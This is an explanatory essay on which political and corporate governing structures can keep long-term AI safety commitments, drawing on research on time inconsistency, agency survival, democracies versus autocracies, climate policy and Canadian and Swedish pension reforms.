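# Which Governing Structures Can Sustain Long-Term AI Safety Commitments

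## Why long-term promises are hard to keep

A long-term AI safety commitment is a public promise by a government or a company to act, or to hold back, even when it would rather not. In a typical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) promises not to release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous until it has adequate safeguards, or a government promises to block such a release. The promise is easy to make when it is announced. It becomes hard to keep if, two years later, tests show the model is dangerous when the company has already spent heavily on it, customers are waiting, and a rival is about to launch something similar.

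Whether a long-term promise is kept depends partly on the people in charge at the time, who may not be the people who made it. It also depends on who has the power to set the promise aside and what consequences they would face for doing so. Governing structures determine that power and those consequences. These structures are the constitution, legislature, agencies and courts in a state, and the board, charter and shareholder votes in a company.

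Economists and political scientists studied this problem for decades before it came up in AI. They describe four main ways a promise can fail. The promiser's own incentives can change, voters or owners can neglect distant benefits, opponents can take control, or the policy can remain officially in place while losing its funding, staff or force.

### When the best plan stops being best

Time inconsistency occurs when the plan that is best in advance is no longer the one its maker prefers when the time comes to act. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses are built, the best choice is to protect them with costly dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no defences. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can predict that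 the government will prefer to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Each decision makes sense given the one before it, but the outcome is worse than under the original plan.

Nobody in this story is short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume policymakers who agree on their goals, know what their actions will do and weigh the whole future. The failure comes from choosing the best action at each date while taking the past as given, because that procedure leaves out the effect that tomorrow's expected choice has on what people do today. Their remedy is a rule that takes the later choice away, such as a law against building on the plain. Patents work like this too. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but a government that did so would get fewer inventions. (Their best-known application, to inflation,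 matters for central banks.)

Binding rules can do harm by preventing exceptions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods but one day sweeps away homes. Under a strict rule against bailouts, the victims would get no government aid.

The flood plain example applies fairly directly to AI. A regulator might promise to withdraw any model it finds unsafe, but if hospitals and banks have built their work around one, withdrawing it would hurt them badly. They can foresee that the regulator will hesitate, so they have less reason to be careful about which model they rely on. A company has a simpler reason to break such a promise. When the test results arrive, it has already paid for the training, and most of the revenue is still to come.

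### Benefits that nobody sees

Weak long-term policy is usually blamed on impatient voters. *Governing for the long term* (Jacobs 2011) lists voters' scarce attention as one of three hurdles to long-term policy. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009), which compared American disaster spending with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. The paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage.

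Election returns can't show why voters behave this way, though. Jacobs and Matthews ran an experiment to find out, reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future* (2012). According to *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013), they showed Americans a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to avert a funding crisis in Social Security, the public pension. Some respondents read that the crisis was five years away and others that it was 40. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among those who read the five-year version. But the gap appeared only among people who had little trust in government, and the researchers found little sign of plain impatience. Respondents doubted that politicians would keep their side of the bargain for 40 years.

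Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that public support for disaster prevention is weak. In their national surveys, large majorities backed more spending on prevention even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and this held among people who distrust government. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters may not hear about prevention because, unlike relief, it does not follow a newsworthy event.

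On this evidence, simple myopia looks like the weakest explanation. That is mildly encouraging, because a government can work on distrust and lack of information. But individual officeholders still get little credit for preventing a disaster. A company's owners have even less reason to prevent one. They collect the revenue from a release, while strangers would bear much of the harm if it went badly.

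### Turnover and the arithmetic of survival

Political turnover replaces the people who made a policy with people who may oppose it. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, measured its effect on public bodies, using 426 United States agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them were gone (59%, though Lewis gives 62%). An earlier count found only 27 closures among 421 agencies, but it left out every agency both created and closed between its two survey dates, 1923 and 1973.

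Lewis estimates changes in the hazard rate, the chance that an existing agency ends in a given year. A president from the party opposed to the one in office when the agency was created raises that rate by about 67%. A switch from one party controlling both the White House and Congress to the other party controlling both raises it by 236%.

If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. Small differences in *h* add up. Lewis's agencies died at a rate of roughly 3.8% a year (251 closures over 6,550 agency-years), which makes a useful middle case:

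| Yearly hazard rate | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 3.8% | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A constant hazard rate is a simplification, because risk changes with the government and differs between policies. If a body with a 2% annual hazard spends ten of its twenty years under an unfriendly president, Lewis's 67% increase in hazard lowers its chance of lasting all twenty years from 67% to about 58%. If half the policies in a group have a 1% hazard and half have 9%, the average starts at 5% but falls as the fragile policies end. After 20 years, 48% of the group remains, compared with 36% if every policy had a constant 5% hazard.

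Real policies seem to become less likely to change as they age. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or narrowly rejected since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, and the gap between the two groups shrank mostly in the first few decades. On this evidence, laws last much longer than agencies. Part of the difference arises because Lewis counts an agency as dead even when its work moves elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

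### Alive on paper

Survival counts can also err in the other direction, because a body may keep its name and statute while doing very little. Hollowing out is the loss of a policy's money, staff, powers or strictness while it formally survives. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how a US president can do this to an agency by leaving posts empty, going without permanent leaders, moving money elsewhere, sidelining experts, assigning busywork and damaging the agency's reputation. A president can usually deprive an enforcement office of money and staff without going through the public procedure required to repeal a rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

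In *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, Freeman and Jacobs wrote in February 2025 that events had already gone further than their article described. The administration reportedly planned to keep only about 290 of the 10,000 staff of the US Agency for International Development. It had halted all work at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It had also fired members of two labour and employment commissions, leaving both without the quorum they need for most formal decisions. Congress had not repealed any of the laws authorising these bodies.

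A policy can weaken even when nobody opposes it. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use "drift" to describe a policy whose results change because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. A safety test written for one generation of AI models and never revised would drift in this sense, even if every developer kept passing it honestly.

### What can hold a promise in place

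Veto players are the most studied safeguard. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines them as the individuals or bodies whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a party in a governing coalition. *Veto Players*, a book by Tsebelis, argues that policy is harder to change when there are more of them or their views are further apart. This makes a promise harder to adopt, but also harder to reverse once adopted. It also makes the promise harder to repair, so a system with many veto players is exposed to drift. Veto players offer little protection against hollowing out, which requires no change in the law.

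Delegation hands the decision to an agency that doesn't face the next election. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, but he still concluded that an agency politicians can easily close is a weak way of binding them. Delegation also does little to win public support. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reports experiments in which putting unelected, non-partisan officials in charge of a budget barely raised support for public investment. Placing the tax revenue in a dedicated trust fund did raise it.

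Automatic adjustment changes a policy by formula, without a new political decision. The promise is then kept by default, and a politician who wants to stop the adjustment has to act openly. But the formula needs a measure that statisticians can agree on, such as life expectancy or the price level, and they have no comparable index of how dangerous an AI model is.

Constituencies are groups that benefit from a policy and will organise to defend it. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, asks why some presidential orders last when a successor could cancel them with a signature. Presidents have cancelled or restored the Mexico City policy, which denies federal money to foreign-aid groups that facilitate or advocate abortion, each time the White House has changed party since 1985. By contrast, the Obama administration told prosecutors to leave state-legal cannabis markets alone, and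 two years after President Trump's attorney general formally withdrew that instruction in January 2018, there was no clear sign that enforcement had resumed.

Foster explains this with a two-stage model. First, a group too weak to get a law through Congress obtains an order from a friendly president. Then a hostile president and Congress take over. If the order has by then given the group enough new resources, as legal sales did for the cannabis industry, the group can fight hard enough to keep the policy. Political scientists call this policy feedback. The model also implies that laws outlast orders partly because the groups that get laws are stronger to begin with than those that settle for orders.

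Freitas-Groff found no evidence in his study of referendums that policies build their own support over time. His data fit better with the explanation that people stop paying attention and nobody gets round to repeal. The two explanations may hold for different policies, since few referendums create an industry with revenue to protect, but neither is good news for AI safety. The people an AI rule would save from a disaster don't know who they are and are unlikely to organise, although firms that sell testing or auditing might. Attention to AI may well grow, and Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted somewhat less where interest in them was likely to rise after the vote.

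Courts are the remaining safeguard. The economist David Henderson describes the United States Constitution, enforced by independent judges, as one answer to the credibility problem Kydland and Prescott identified. But judges can enforce only legal duties, and many company pledges create none. Even where a duty exists, courts offer weak protection against the hollowing out of an institution. Freeman and Jacobs point out that the US Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements. Judges temporarily blocked several of the 2025 measures, but staff may have left by the time a case ends.

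### Durability is not merit

Durability here means how long a commitment keeps its substance, not just its name or legal existence. It does not measure whether the commitment was a good idea. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in place or absent for reasons unrelated to what voters now want, and inattention preserves bad laws as well as good ones. An AI rule aimed at the wrong danger could absorb money and expertise for decades.

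A sensible commitment has to resist temptation but still change in response to evidence. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is giving in to temptation or responding to evidence. A company that wants to escape an expensive promise will say that it has learned something new, and sometimes that will be true. It helps if someone other than the company decides whether the new evidence is strong enough to justify changing the promise.

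### How AI differs from pensions and climate

AI capabilities change within months, while laws and agencies take years to set up. A pension system can still work if it is corrected slowly, but an AI safety rule may be out of date before the body that enforces it is staffed.

Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so anyone who wants to drop a precaution can find a serious person who thinks it unnecessary. Actuaries, by contrast, can count the people who will retire in 30 years, because those people are already at work.

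Competition also makes long-term promises hard to keep. Unlike a town that raises its levees, which is safer whatever other towns do, a developer that holds back a model may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that releases a similar one, and the public then faces the danger anyway. The developer therefore has a respectable argument for breaking its promise as well as a selfish one. Climate policy has a slower version of this problem. At least one leading AI company has already dropped a pledge to pause.

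A constant yearly hazard rate is a poor guide to how long AI commitments will last, because they are most likely to be broken when keeping them requires a large sacrifice. A pledge with a 5% chance of being broken each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years. If it must also survive one such moment, with a 50% chance of failing, its chance of lasting five years drops to 39%.

### Four questions for each case

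The same questions apply to a pension law, a flood-defence fund and a company's safety policy:

1. *What did the promiser promise?* Vague wording lets a promise lapse without anyone visibly breaking it.
2. *Who could undo it?* This includes people who could starve it of money or staff without repealing anything.
3. *What would undoing it cost them?* The cost might be a lost vote, a lawsuit, angry investors or nothing at all.
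4. *What happened when keeping the promise became expensive?* Many commitments have never faced such a moment, and their survival so far is weak evidence that they would get through one.

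## What cross-country studies find about democracies and autocracies

If elections make governments short-sighted, a government that never faces one might look further ahead. This is one of the main practical arguments for autocracy, and researchers can check it against the records of more than a hundred countries. The economists Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) test it most directly in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* Their short answer is "probably not".

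### The argument over far-sighted autocrats

Amartya Sen named the best-known version of the argument the "Lee thesis", after Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades. On this view, a ruler who doesn't have to win votes or placate a hostile press can accept sacrifices today for gains much later. Supporters point to long spells of fast growth under autocracy in China, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Some add that poor countries should grow first and become democratic afterwards.

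In 1993, the economist Mancur Olson argued that even a selfish ruler has reason to invest in his country if he expects to stay in power, because he collects a share of its future output. Suppose a canal costs the ruler 100 and adds 20 a year to national output, of which he takes half in tax. He earns 10 a year and recovers the cost in ten years. The canal is therefore worth building if he expects to rule for twenty years, but not if he expects a coup within five. Olson thought dynastic rulers would plan even further ahead.

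This kind of foresight has limits. If the canal added only 8 a year, the country would recover the cost in 12.5 years but the ruler would need 25, so even the secure ruler would refuse to build it. He also loses nothing from a disaster that strikes after his reign.

Critics doubt that a ruler's interests line up with growth even this well. James Robinson objected in 1998 that property rights and the rule of law help an economy but threaten a dictator's hold on power, and that some rulers with a large stake in their economies wrecked them anyway. The political scientist Knutsen argues in *Playing the long game* that an autocrat's advisers may be afraid to voice original or controversial ideas, so a ruler who wants growth may never learn which policies would produce it. Millemaci and colleagues think that being unable to vote out an incompetent leader may be one of the largest drawbacks of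 autocracy.

Abolishing elections doesn't solve time inconsistency either. In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the government breaks its word without any pressure from impatient voters. An autocrat who faces few veto players can start a thirty-year plan quickly, but he or his successor can drop it just as quickly.

### The autocratic gamble

Growth rates vary much more across autocracies than across democracies, a pattern researchers call the autocratic gamble. In the data that Millemaci and colleagues use, covering 1960 to 2019, growth over a decade averaged 2.4% a year in stable democracies and 1.4% in autocracies, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. Growth in the best decade was higher under autocracy than under democracy (13.3% a year against 10.5%), but in the worst decade output shrank by 13.3% a year under autocracy, compared with 4.5% under democracy.

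An autocracy's economic performance can also vary widely over time. Knutsen notes that China's boom since the 1980s followed decades of stagnation, and mass starvation under Mao. Scholars disagree more about average growth. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a research brief from Stanford, concludes that democracies generally have no built-in economic advantage but grow more steadily. Knutsen, partly because autocracies exaggerate their figures, thinks democracy more likely than not raises growth.

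The gamble has two possible explanations. One is that some autocrats care about the public's long-term welfare while others loot the country. The other is that all autocrats look after themselves, and in some countries this happens to require growth. To distinguish between them, Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that a ruler who cared about the public would want good schools and clinics as well as a growing economy. If the first explanation is right, some autocracies should therefore do outstandingly well on schools and clinics too.

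### Measuring "long-term benevolence"

To look for those rulers, they built an index from six ratings by V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that asks experts to score countries' political systems. Three ratings describe whether political elites give public reasons for important policy changes, appeal to the common good, and respect counterarguments. The other three describe to what extent social and infrastructure spending goes to public goods rather than particular groups, and to what extent everyone gets good basic education and healthcare.

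Principal component analysis turns the six ratings into one score. The method puts each rating on a common scale, written *z*, and then finds the weights that make the combined score

*B* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₆*z*₆

vary as much as possible between countries, with the squares of the weights summing to one. Here the weights all fall between 0.39 and 0.43, so the index is close to a plain average. It captures about two-thirds of the variation in the six ratings. Each country gets one score per decade.

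The table shows the gap between stable democracies and all other countries, in standard deviations of the index. The controls include religion, legal tradition, geography and population density. In the last column, a statistical procedure called LASSO selects the controls.

| Decade | No controls | With controls | Controls picked by LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 1970s | 1.78 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
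| 1980s | 1.73 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 1990s | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 2000s | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2010s | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With the ordinary controls, the gap is above 0.85 in all six decades and above 1 in four of them. If scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.85 would move a country from the middle of the ranking to above about 80% of the others. The gap has shrunk since the 1960s, though the sample also grew from 98 countries to 149.

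The economists compare whole distributions because an average could still hide a few autocracies that score very well. One group *first-order stochastically dominates* another if, whatever pass mark you choose, at least as large a share of the first group reaches it, and for some pass marks a larger share does. Suppose five democracies score 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and five autocracies score 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Four democracies and three autocracies reach a pass mark of 4, and two democracies and one autocracy reach 8. Whatever the pass mark, at least as many democracies as autocracies reach it, so the democracies dominate. If the best autocracy scored 10 instead of 8, the democracies would still have the higher average, but they would no longer dominate, because one autocracy and no democracies would reach a pass mark of 10.

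Democracies do much better than autocracies on the benevolence index, but not on economic growth. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the index's twenty highest scorers, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the twenty lowest. Turkmenistan, Bangladesh and Cambodia were in the bottom twenty even though their economies each grew by more than 5% a year. This pattern seems to fit Olson's self-interested ruler much better than Lee's far-sighted one.

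### How far to trust the index

Half of the index rates the quality of public argument, which a democracy is likely to do well on almost by definition. An autocracy that planned carefully behind closed doors would score lower for its secrecy. Millemaci and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the three ratings of what the state provides, and democracies still dominated. But the narrower index is less informative in one respect. When a country's score on the full index rises, public investment tends to rise in the following years, which suggests that the full index reflects a government's actual priorities, whereas the narrower index doesn't predict investment.

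Those three ratings measure results, which depend on money as well as on what a government wants. A well-meaning ruler of a poor country may still preside over bad clinics. When the economists leave out high-income countries, the gap between democracies and autocracies shrinks by about 40% on equal education and about 30% on equal healthcare. The overall pattern remains, so differences in wealth don't fully explain it.

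A harder problem is that whatever makes a society democratic may also make it good at running schools. The usual remedy is an instrument, which changes the chance of democracy but affects the outcome in no other way. The economists use two. One is the share of farmland suited to irrigation, which is associated with less democracy today, perhaps because small elites could control the water. The other is exposure to the medieval Church, whose marriage rules broke up powerful clans and may have helped participatory government develop.

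With these instruments, the gap grows to between 1.6 and 2.2 standard deviations, but I would not put much weight on estimates this large.

The instruments predict democracy only weakly in three of the six decades. The Church may also have shaped schooling and healthcare directly by founding schools and hospitals, which would make it an invalid instrument. Millemaci and colleagues claim only to have shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who still believes in benevolent autocrats has to argue that the societies able to produce them tend to become democracies instead.

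That reading seems fair but narrow. None of the six ratings measures whether a government prepares for rare disasters or keeps promises that become burdensome. A country can score well by treating its current citizens decently and still neglect dangers thirty years away.

### Old rulers, long reigns and heirs

Studies of individual leaders give Olson some support. Millemaci and colleagues cite work from the 1990s which found that long-serving autocrats tend to protect property rights better. *No Country for Old Men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, 2011) models a dictator who spreads the country's resources over his expected reign, and who therefore invests less as death or overthrow approaches. It tests the model on dictators from 116 countries, comparing each dictator with himself at other ages. Growth fell as the time horizon shortened, so a long reign encourages planning at first but discourages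 it near the end.

An heir might solve the problem of the ageing ruler. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) studied leaders from 1874 to 2004 and found higher growth under hereditary leaders, but only where other institutions placed weak constraints on them. Hereditary leaders made up 6.4% of the sample. Hereditary rule seems to partly substitute for those constraints, but few modern autocracies have it.

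Succession matters more when one person holds so much power. Jones and Olken found in 2005 that economic growth changed after autocrats died in office but not after democratic leaders did. Democracies replace their leaders more often, but each replacement seems to change less. A thirty-year commitment could therefore suffer more from one unpredictable succession than from several routine elections.

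### Climate promises and climate results

Climate policy resembles AI safety more closely than schooling does, because one country pays now while most of the benefits go to other people later. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracy raised political commitment to limiting climate change. V-Dem's *The Case for Democracy*, a policy brief, reports that full democracies set targets under the Paris Agreement that were on average 1.6°C lower than those of full autocracies.

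Bättig and Bernauer did not find the same clear benefit for emissions. Baragwanath and Gulzar (2026) review the wider research in *Democracy and the Environment* and describe the link between democracy and environmental results as weakly positive at best.

Some of the apparent progress comes from moving pollution abroad. A country can cut its own emissions by importing steel it used to make. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025), in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, examined 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 and found that democracies do more of this. In the more democratic countries, domestic emissions were about 1.75 tonnes per person lower when offshoring was high than when it was low. In the less democratic ones, the difference was about 0.75 tonnes. These are correlations, but they suggest how a government can technically keep a promise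 without delivering much of its benefit.

Autocracies have a different weakness, which is getting local officials to enforce policy. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (Shen 2024) argues that an autocracy can write good climate policy faster than a democracy, provided its leaders care about the subject and listen to scientists. To detect cheating in enforcement, a central government can rely on its own inspections ("police patrols") or on complaints from citizens, journalists and campaigners ("fire alarms"). Democracies receive many such complaints with little effort. Autocracies frighten or silence the people who would make them, so they need more inspections.

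In China's carbon market, for example, contractors hired to check companies' emissions data knowingly helped fake it. Repeated surprise inspections by central teams have reduced cheating on other pollutants, so autocracies can narrow the gap, but at a high cost. Shen thinks the final step, turning enforcement into lower emissions, depends more on a country's level of development than on its regime.

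Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, studied 160 countries from 1991 to 2022 and found that democratic backsliding had no detectable effect on the number of climate policies or on emissions. But their policy measure counts only adoption, so it would miss governments dismantling or weakening existing policies. Emissions might eventually reflect the damage, but they change slowly.

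### Infrastructure and debt

Autocracies have a reputation for building infrastructure. Knutsen gives the example of a dam that electrifies a country's factories but displaces millions of people, a project that a democratic government would struggle to persuade its voters to accept. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Infrastructure* describes growing concern that democracies are losing their ability to deliver complex public projects, especially compared with autocracies.

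Deacon found in 2009 that democracies were better than autocracies at providing roads, safe water and sanitation. *Democracy and public goods revisited*, which covers 140 states from 2000 to 2015, disputes this for water. It finds that access to water varies little with the national regime after controlling for economic development. In poor states, though, access was better where local elections were free and competitive, and the advantage grew the longer local democracy had lasted.

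A new road or railway isn't good evidence that an autocrat cares about the future. *Building Dictatorships* (Dann, 2026) argues that some modern autocrats build on a large scale because people can see the results and credit the ruler. *The Dark Side of Infrastructure*, by González, Miquel-Florensa and colleagues, shows that in Paraguay under the dictator Alfredo Stroessner, proximity to roads also made it easier for the state to repress people and to hand land illegally to its allies.

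Public debt is a more direct test of foresight, since later taxpayers must repay what a government borrows for today's spending. *Sustainability and Regime Type* (Wurster, 2011) includes debt as a share of national output among nine measures of how well some 140 countries provide for the future. Wurster notes that some established democracies have bigger economic and social problems than one would assume, while some autocracies seem to have done as well or better. Democracies have no clear advantage here. The debt ratio is also hard to interpret, because a low figure can mean that a government is prudent, that it sells a lot of oil, or that nobody will lend to it.

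### What averages leave out

These studies mostly give every country the same weight, so Barbados counts for as much as China. Their results are a poor guide to any one country. Singapore outscored most democracies on the benevolence index, and a forecast based only on its regime would have been badly wrong. Bernauer and Böhmelt give a similar warning about the United States, where democratic backsliding and the dismantling of federal climate policy have happened together, even though the worldwide data show no such pattern.

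"Democracy" also covers several institutions that may have different effects. Alvarez Barreno (2025), in *Executive Constraints and Economic Growth*, separates parliament's power to control the government from voters' power to replace it, and finds that parliamentary control is associated with more private investment. This fits the idea that investors trust a government more when someone can stop it from reversing its decisions. Baragwanath and Gulzar likewise emphasize particular institutions more than regime type. They conclude that good environmental policy needs institutions that align incentives, spread information and match the time horizon of the problem, and that autocracies sometimes have such institutions.

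The averages help least with a technology that few countries build. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, and regressions are of little use for studying two countries. The spread of outcomes may matter more than the average. A badly run economy mostly harms the people who live in it, but an AI disaster could cross borders, so everyone would have a stake in how the most careless country behaves. The autocratic gamble is a limited reason to worry about that, since it concerns growth and nobody has shown that safety policy varies in the same way.

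## Pension reform in Sweden, Canada and France

Pensions are a good case for studying why one democracy keeps an expensive promise while another drops it, because many governments have faced the same unpopular choice. Averages across a hundred countries can't explain that difference. Most public pension systems are pay-as-you-go, meaning this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners. When people live longer and have fewer children, a government can charge workers more, pay pensioners less, raise the retirement age, or leave the shortfall to its successors.

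Canada and Sweden have broadly kept the pension reforms they adopted in the 1990s, while France suspended its 2023 reform less than three years after adopting it.

### Paying now or passing the bill on

Jacobs argues that a policy requiring sacrifices now for benefits later must overcome three obstacles. One is electoral risk, so politicians need something to protect them from losing votes, such as a weak opposition or an emergency that justifies the sacrifices.

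Unreliable predictions also make reform harder, because people are reluctant to pay now for a benefit that may not arrive. In 1977 the US Congress passed what was then the country's largest peacetime tax increase. Projections showed Social Security in balance for the next 50 years, but by 1982 it was close to bankruptcy again.

The remaining hurdle, which he calls institutional capacity, concerns organised groups such as unions and employers. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, points out that these groups follow distant consequences much more closely than voters do, but that this doesn't make them keen to pay. For example, employers who expect payroll taxes to soar in 30 years could accept a higher tax now to build up a fund, or lobby for a law that cuts future pensions. They will prefer the cut if they can get it, because it costs them nothing. Jacobs calls the fund a "policy investment"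 and the cut "delayed redistribution".

Whether governments can pass long-term pension reform depends on who can block it. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had a disciplined majority in a centralised state, cut Britain's future earnings-related pensions in 1986, and the cuts took full effect only in 2010. In the United States, business and its allies could block subsidies from general taxation, while unions and pensioners' groups could block large benefit cuts. Both sides feared inaction more than compromise, so they settled for immediate payroll tax increases in 1977 and again in 1983.

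This complicates the usual view that veto players make a promise harder to adopt. They can also push rival groups to pay for a real solution by blocking easier options. But the theory rests on a few cases, and Jacobs chose ones in which politicians were already protected from electoral backlash. Without that protection, he expects that having many veto players would lead to no reform at all.

### Canada builds a fund

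Canada fits the theory well. In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that contributions to the Canada Pension Plan would have to rise from 5.6% of covered earnings to 14.2% by 2030. The plan was in no immediate danger, but the governing Liberals could act with less electoral risk because the right had split into rival parties.

Ontario and Quebec each had an effective veto. According to Jacobs, Ontario's conservative government, which was close to business, wanted benefit cuts and a 10% ceiling on contributions. Quebec's government had ties to the unions and wanted to rely almost entirely on raising contributions over time. The 1998 reform raised the contribution rate to 9.9% within six years, trimmed benefits modestly and put the surplus into a fund. On covered earnings of $30,000, the combined contribution of worker and employer rose from $1,680 a year to $2,970. At the projected 2030 rate,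 it would have been $4,260.

A large fund would tempt any finance minister, so Canada gave this one to a new body, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests at arm's length from government. The fund lost 18.6% in the year to March 2009 but held more than C$700 billion by March 2025. The contribution rate stayed at 9.9% after the 2009 loss, and it has risen since only because governments agreed in 2016 to add benefits.

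Still, actuaries have kept finding the 9.9% contribution rate sufficient, so no government has had to choose between raising contributions again and cutting benefits. If a shortfall appears and ministers can't agree on a response, a formula raises contributions and freezes the indexing of pensions, but it has never been used. The vetoes also don't stop a province from leaving. In 2023 Alberta's government published a report claiming that the province would be entitled to more than half of the fund if it set up its own plan.

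### Sweden's five-party agreement

In 1994 Sweden's Social Democrats and the four parties of the centre-right government, which together held 88% of the seats in parliament, agreed to replace the old pension system. The Social Democrats took office that autumn and kept to the deal. According to *The new Swedish pension system*, parliament passed most of the legislation in 1998 and the automatic balancing rule in May 2001.

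Sweden's old system based pensions on a person's 15 best-paid years, regardless of cost. The new one fixes the contribution at 18.5% of pensionable income. Investment funds receive 2.5 percentage points of this. The other 16 points pay for current pensions, and the worker receives the same amount as a credit in a personal account. The credit normally grows in line with average incomes.

At retirement, the agency divides the account by a number based on remaining life expectancy. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *How the National Pension System Works* gives the example of someone who retires at 65 with 3 million kronor and a divisor of 17.07, and so receives about 175,700 kronor a year. If people live longer and the divisor rises to 18, the same account pays about 166,700 kronor, without a minister having to announce a cut.

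The reform also spared the people most likely to protest. Those born before 1938 stayed in the old system, those born from 1954 onwards moved to the new one, and those in between got a mixture of the two. The parties kept a standing Pensions Group to look after the agreement, and it now includes all eight parties in parliament.

### How the brake works

Even with fixed contributions and life-expectancy divisors, the system may be unable to pay what it owes. If the workforce shrinks while wages keep rising, pension rights grow faster than the contributions that finance them. Parliament therefore added an automatic brake, which Settergren (2021), head of analysis at the Pensions Agency, calls the system's "final" stabiliser.

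Each year the agency calculates a balance ratio:

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

The contribution asset is a year's contributions multiplied by the average number of years between paying in a krona and drawing it out. The buffer fund is the system's savings, and the liability is what it owes workers and pensioners. If contributions are 100 a year, the average wait is 30 years and the fund holds 430, assets come to 3,430. With liabilities of 3,500, the ratio is 0.98.

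A ratio below 1 activates the brake. Under the original rule, the agency multiplied the growth factor for incomes by the ratio. If incomes grew by 3% and the ratio was 0.98, the index rose by 0.94% (1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094). The current rule applies only a third of the gap between the ratio and 1 each year, so the multiplier in this example is 1 + (0.98 − 1)/3 = 0.9933.

Pensions already in payment get less than the index, because the formula gives new pensioners an advance on future growth and takes it back at 1.6% a year. The original rule would therefore cut these pensions in this example, while the current one lets them rise slightly:

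| | No brake | Original rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income growth multiplied by | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9933 |
| Index rises by | 3.00% | 0.94% | 2.31% |
| Pensions in payment change by | +1.38% | −0.65% | +0.70% |

Other things being equal, the original brake restores balance in one step, while the gentler current one raises the ratio from 0.98 to about 0.987 after one year and 0.994 after three.

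In both versions, once the ratio is back above 1, pensions grow faster than usual until they reach the level they would have had without the brake. Pensioners don't get back what they lost in the meantime.

### The first cut

The 2008 financial crisis pushed the ratio below 1, and because of lags in the calculation, the brake was due to take effect in 2010, an election year. *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* called this a "stress test" for automatic adjustment.

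Before the first adjustment took effect, politicians changed the rule so that the ratio used a three-year average of the buffer fund's value instead of its value at the end of 2008, after the crash. This raised the ratio from about 0.967 to 0.983, which roughly halved the first adjustment and delayed part of the reduction until the next year. Income pensions fell by 3.0% in 2010 and 4.3% in 2011.

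The centre-right government also cut pensioners' taxes. Many pensioners still felt the loss, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report and Sweden's Pensions in 2008* (2010), which notes that pensions had never before fallen in cash terms.

The core of the reform held. The contribution rate didn't change, the formula did cut pensions, and parliament didn't top up the system from general taxation. The brake stopped applying in 2018, after the catch-up. But the state budget funded the tax cuts, so taxpayers in general covered part of a loss that the pension system was supposed to absorb itself.

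The parties then permanently weakened the brake. In 2014 the Pensions Group agreed to make pensions less volatile, which led to the rule that closes only a third of the gap each year. Whether this was an improvement is partly a matter of judgment, because a slower brake reduces abrupt swings, which helped nobody, but leaves a larger deficit in place if the next crisis lasts. The new version has not been tested in a lasting crisis. The Swedish Government's *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026), a bill on surpluses, describes the 2010 activation as the only one so far.

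Lately the temptation has instead been to pay out surpluses. The balance ratio rose from 1.0347 in 2019 to 1.1695 in 2026. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Pensionsmyndighetens presentation* (2026) attributes the rise to higher pension ages, growth in the buffer funds and more contributors. In June 2026, three months before a general election, parliament passed an "accelerator pedal" that pays out a third of any surplus above a ratio of 1.15. At the 2026 ratio, that would add 0.65% to pensions.

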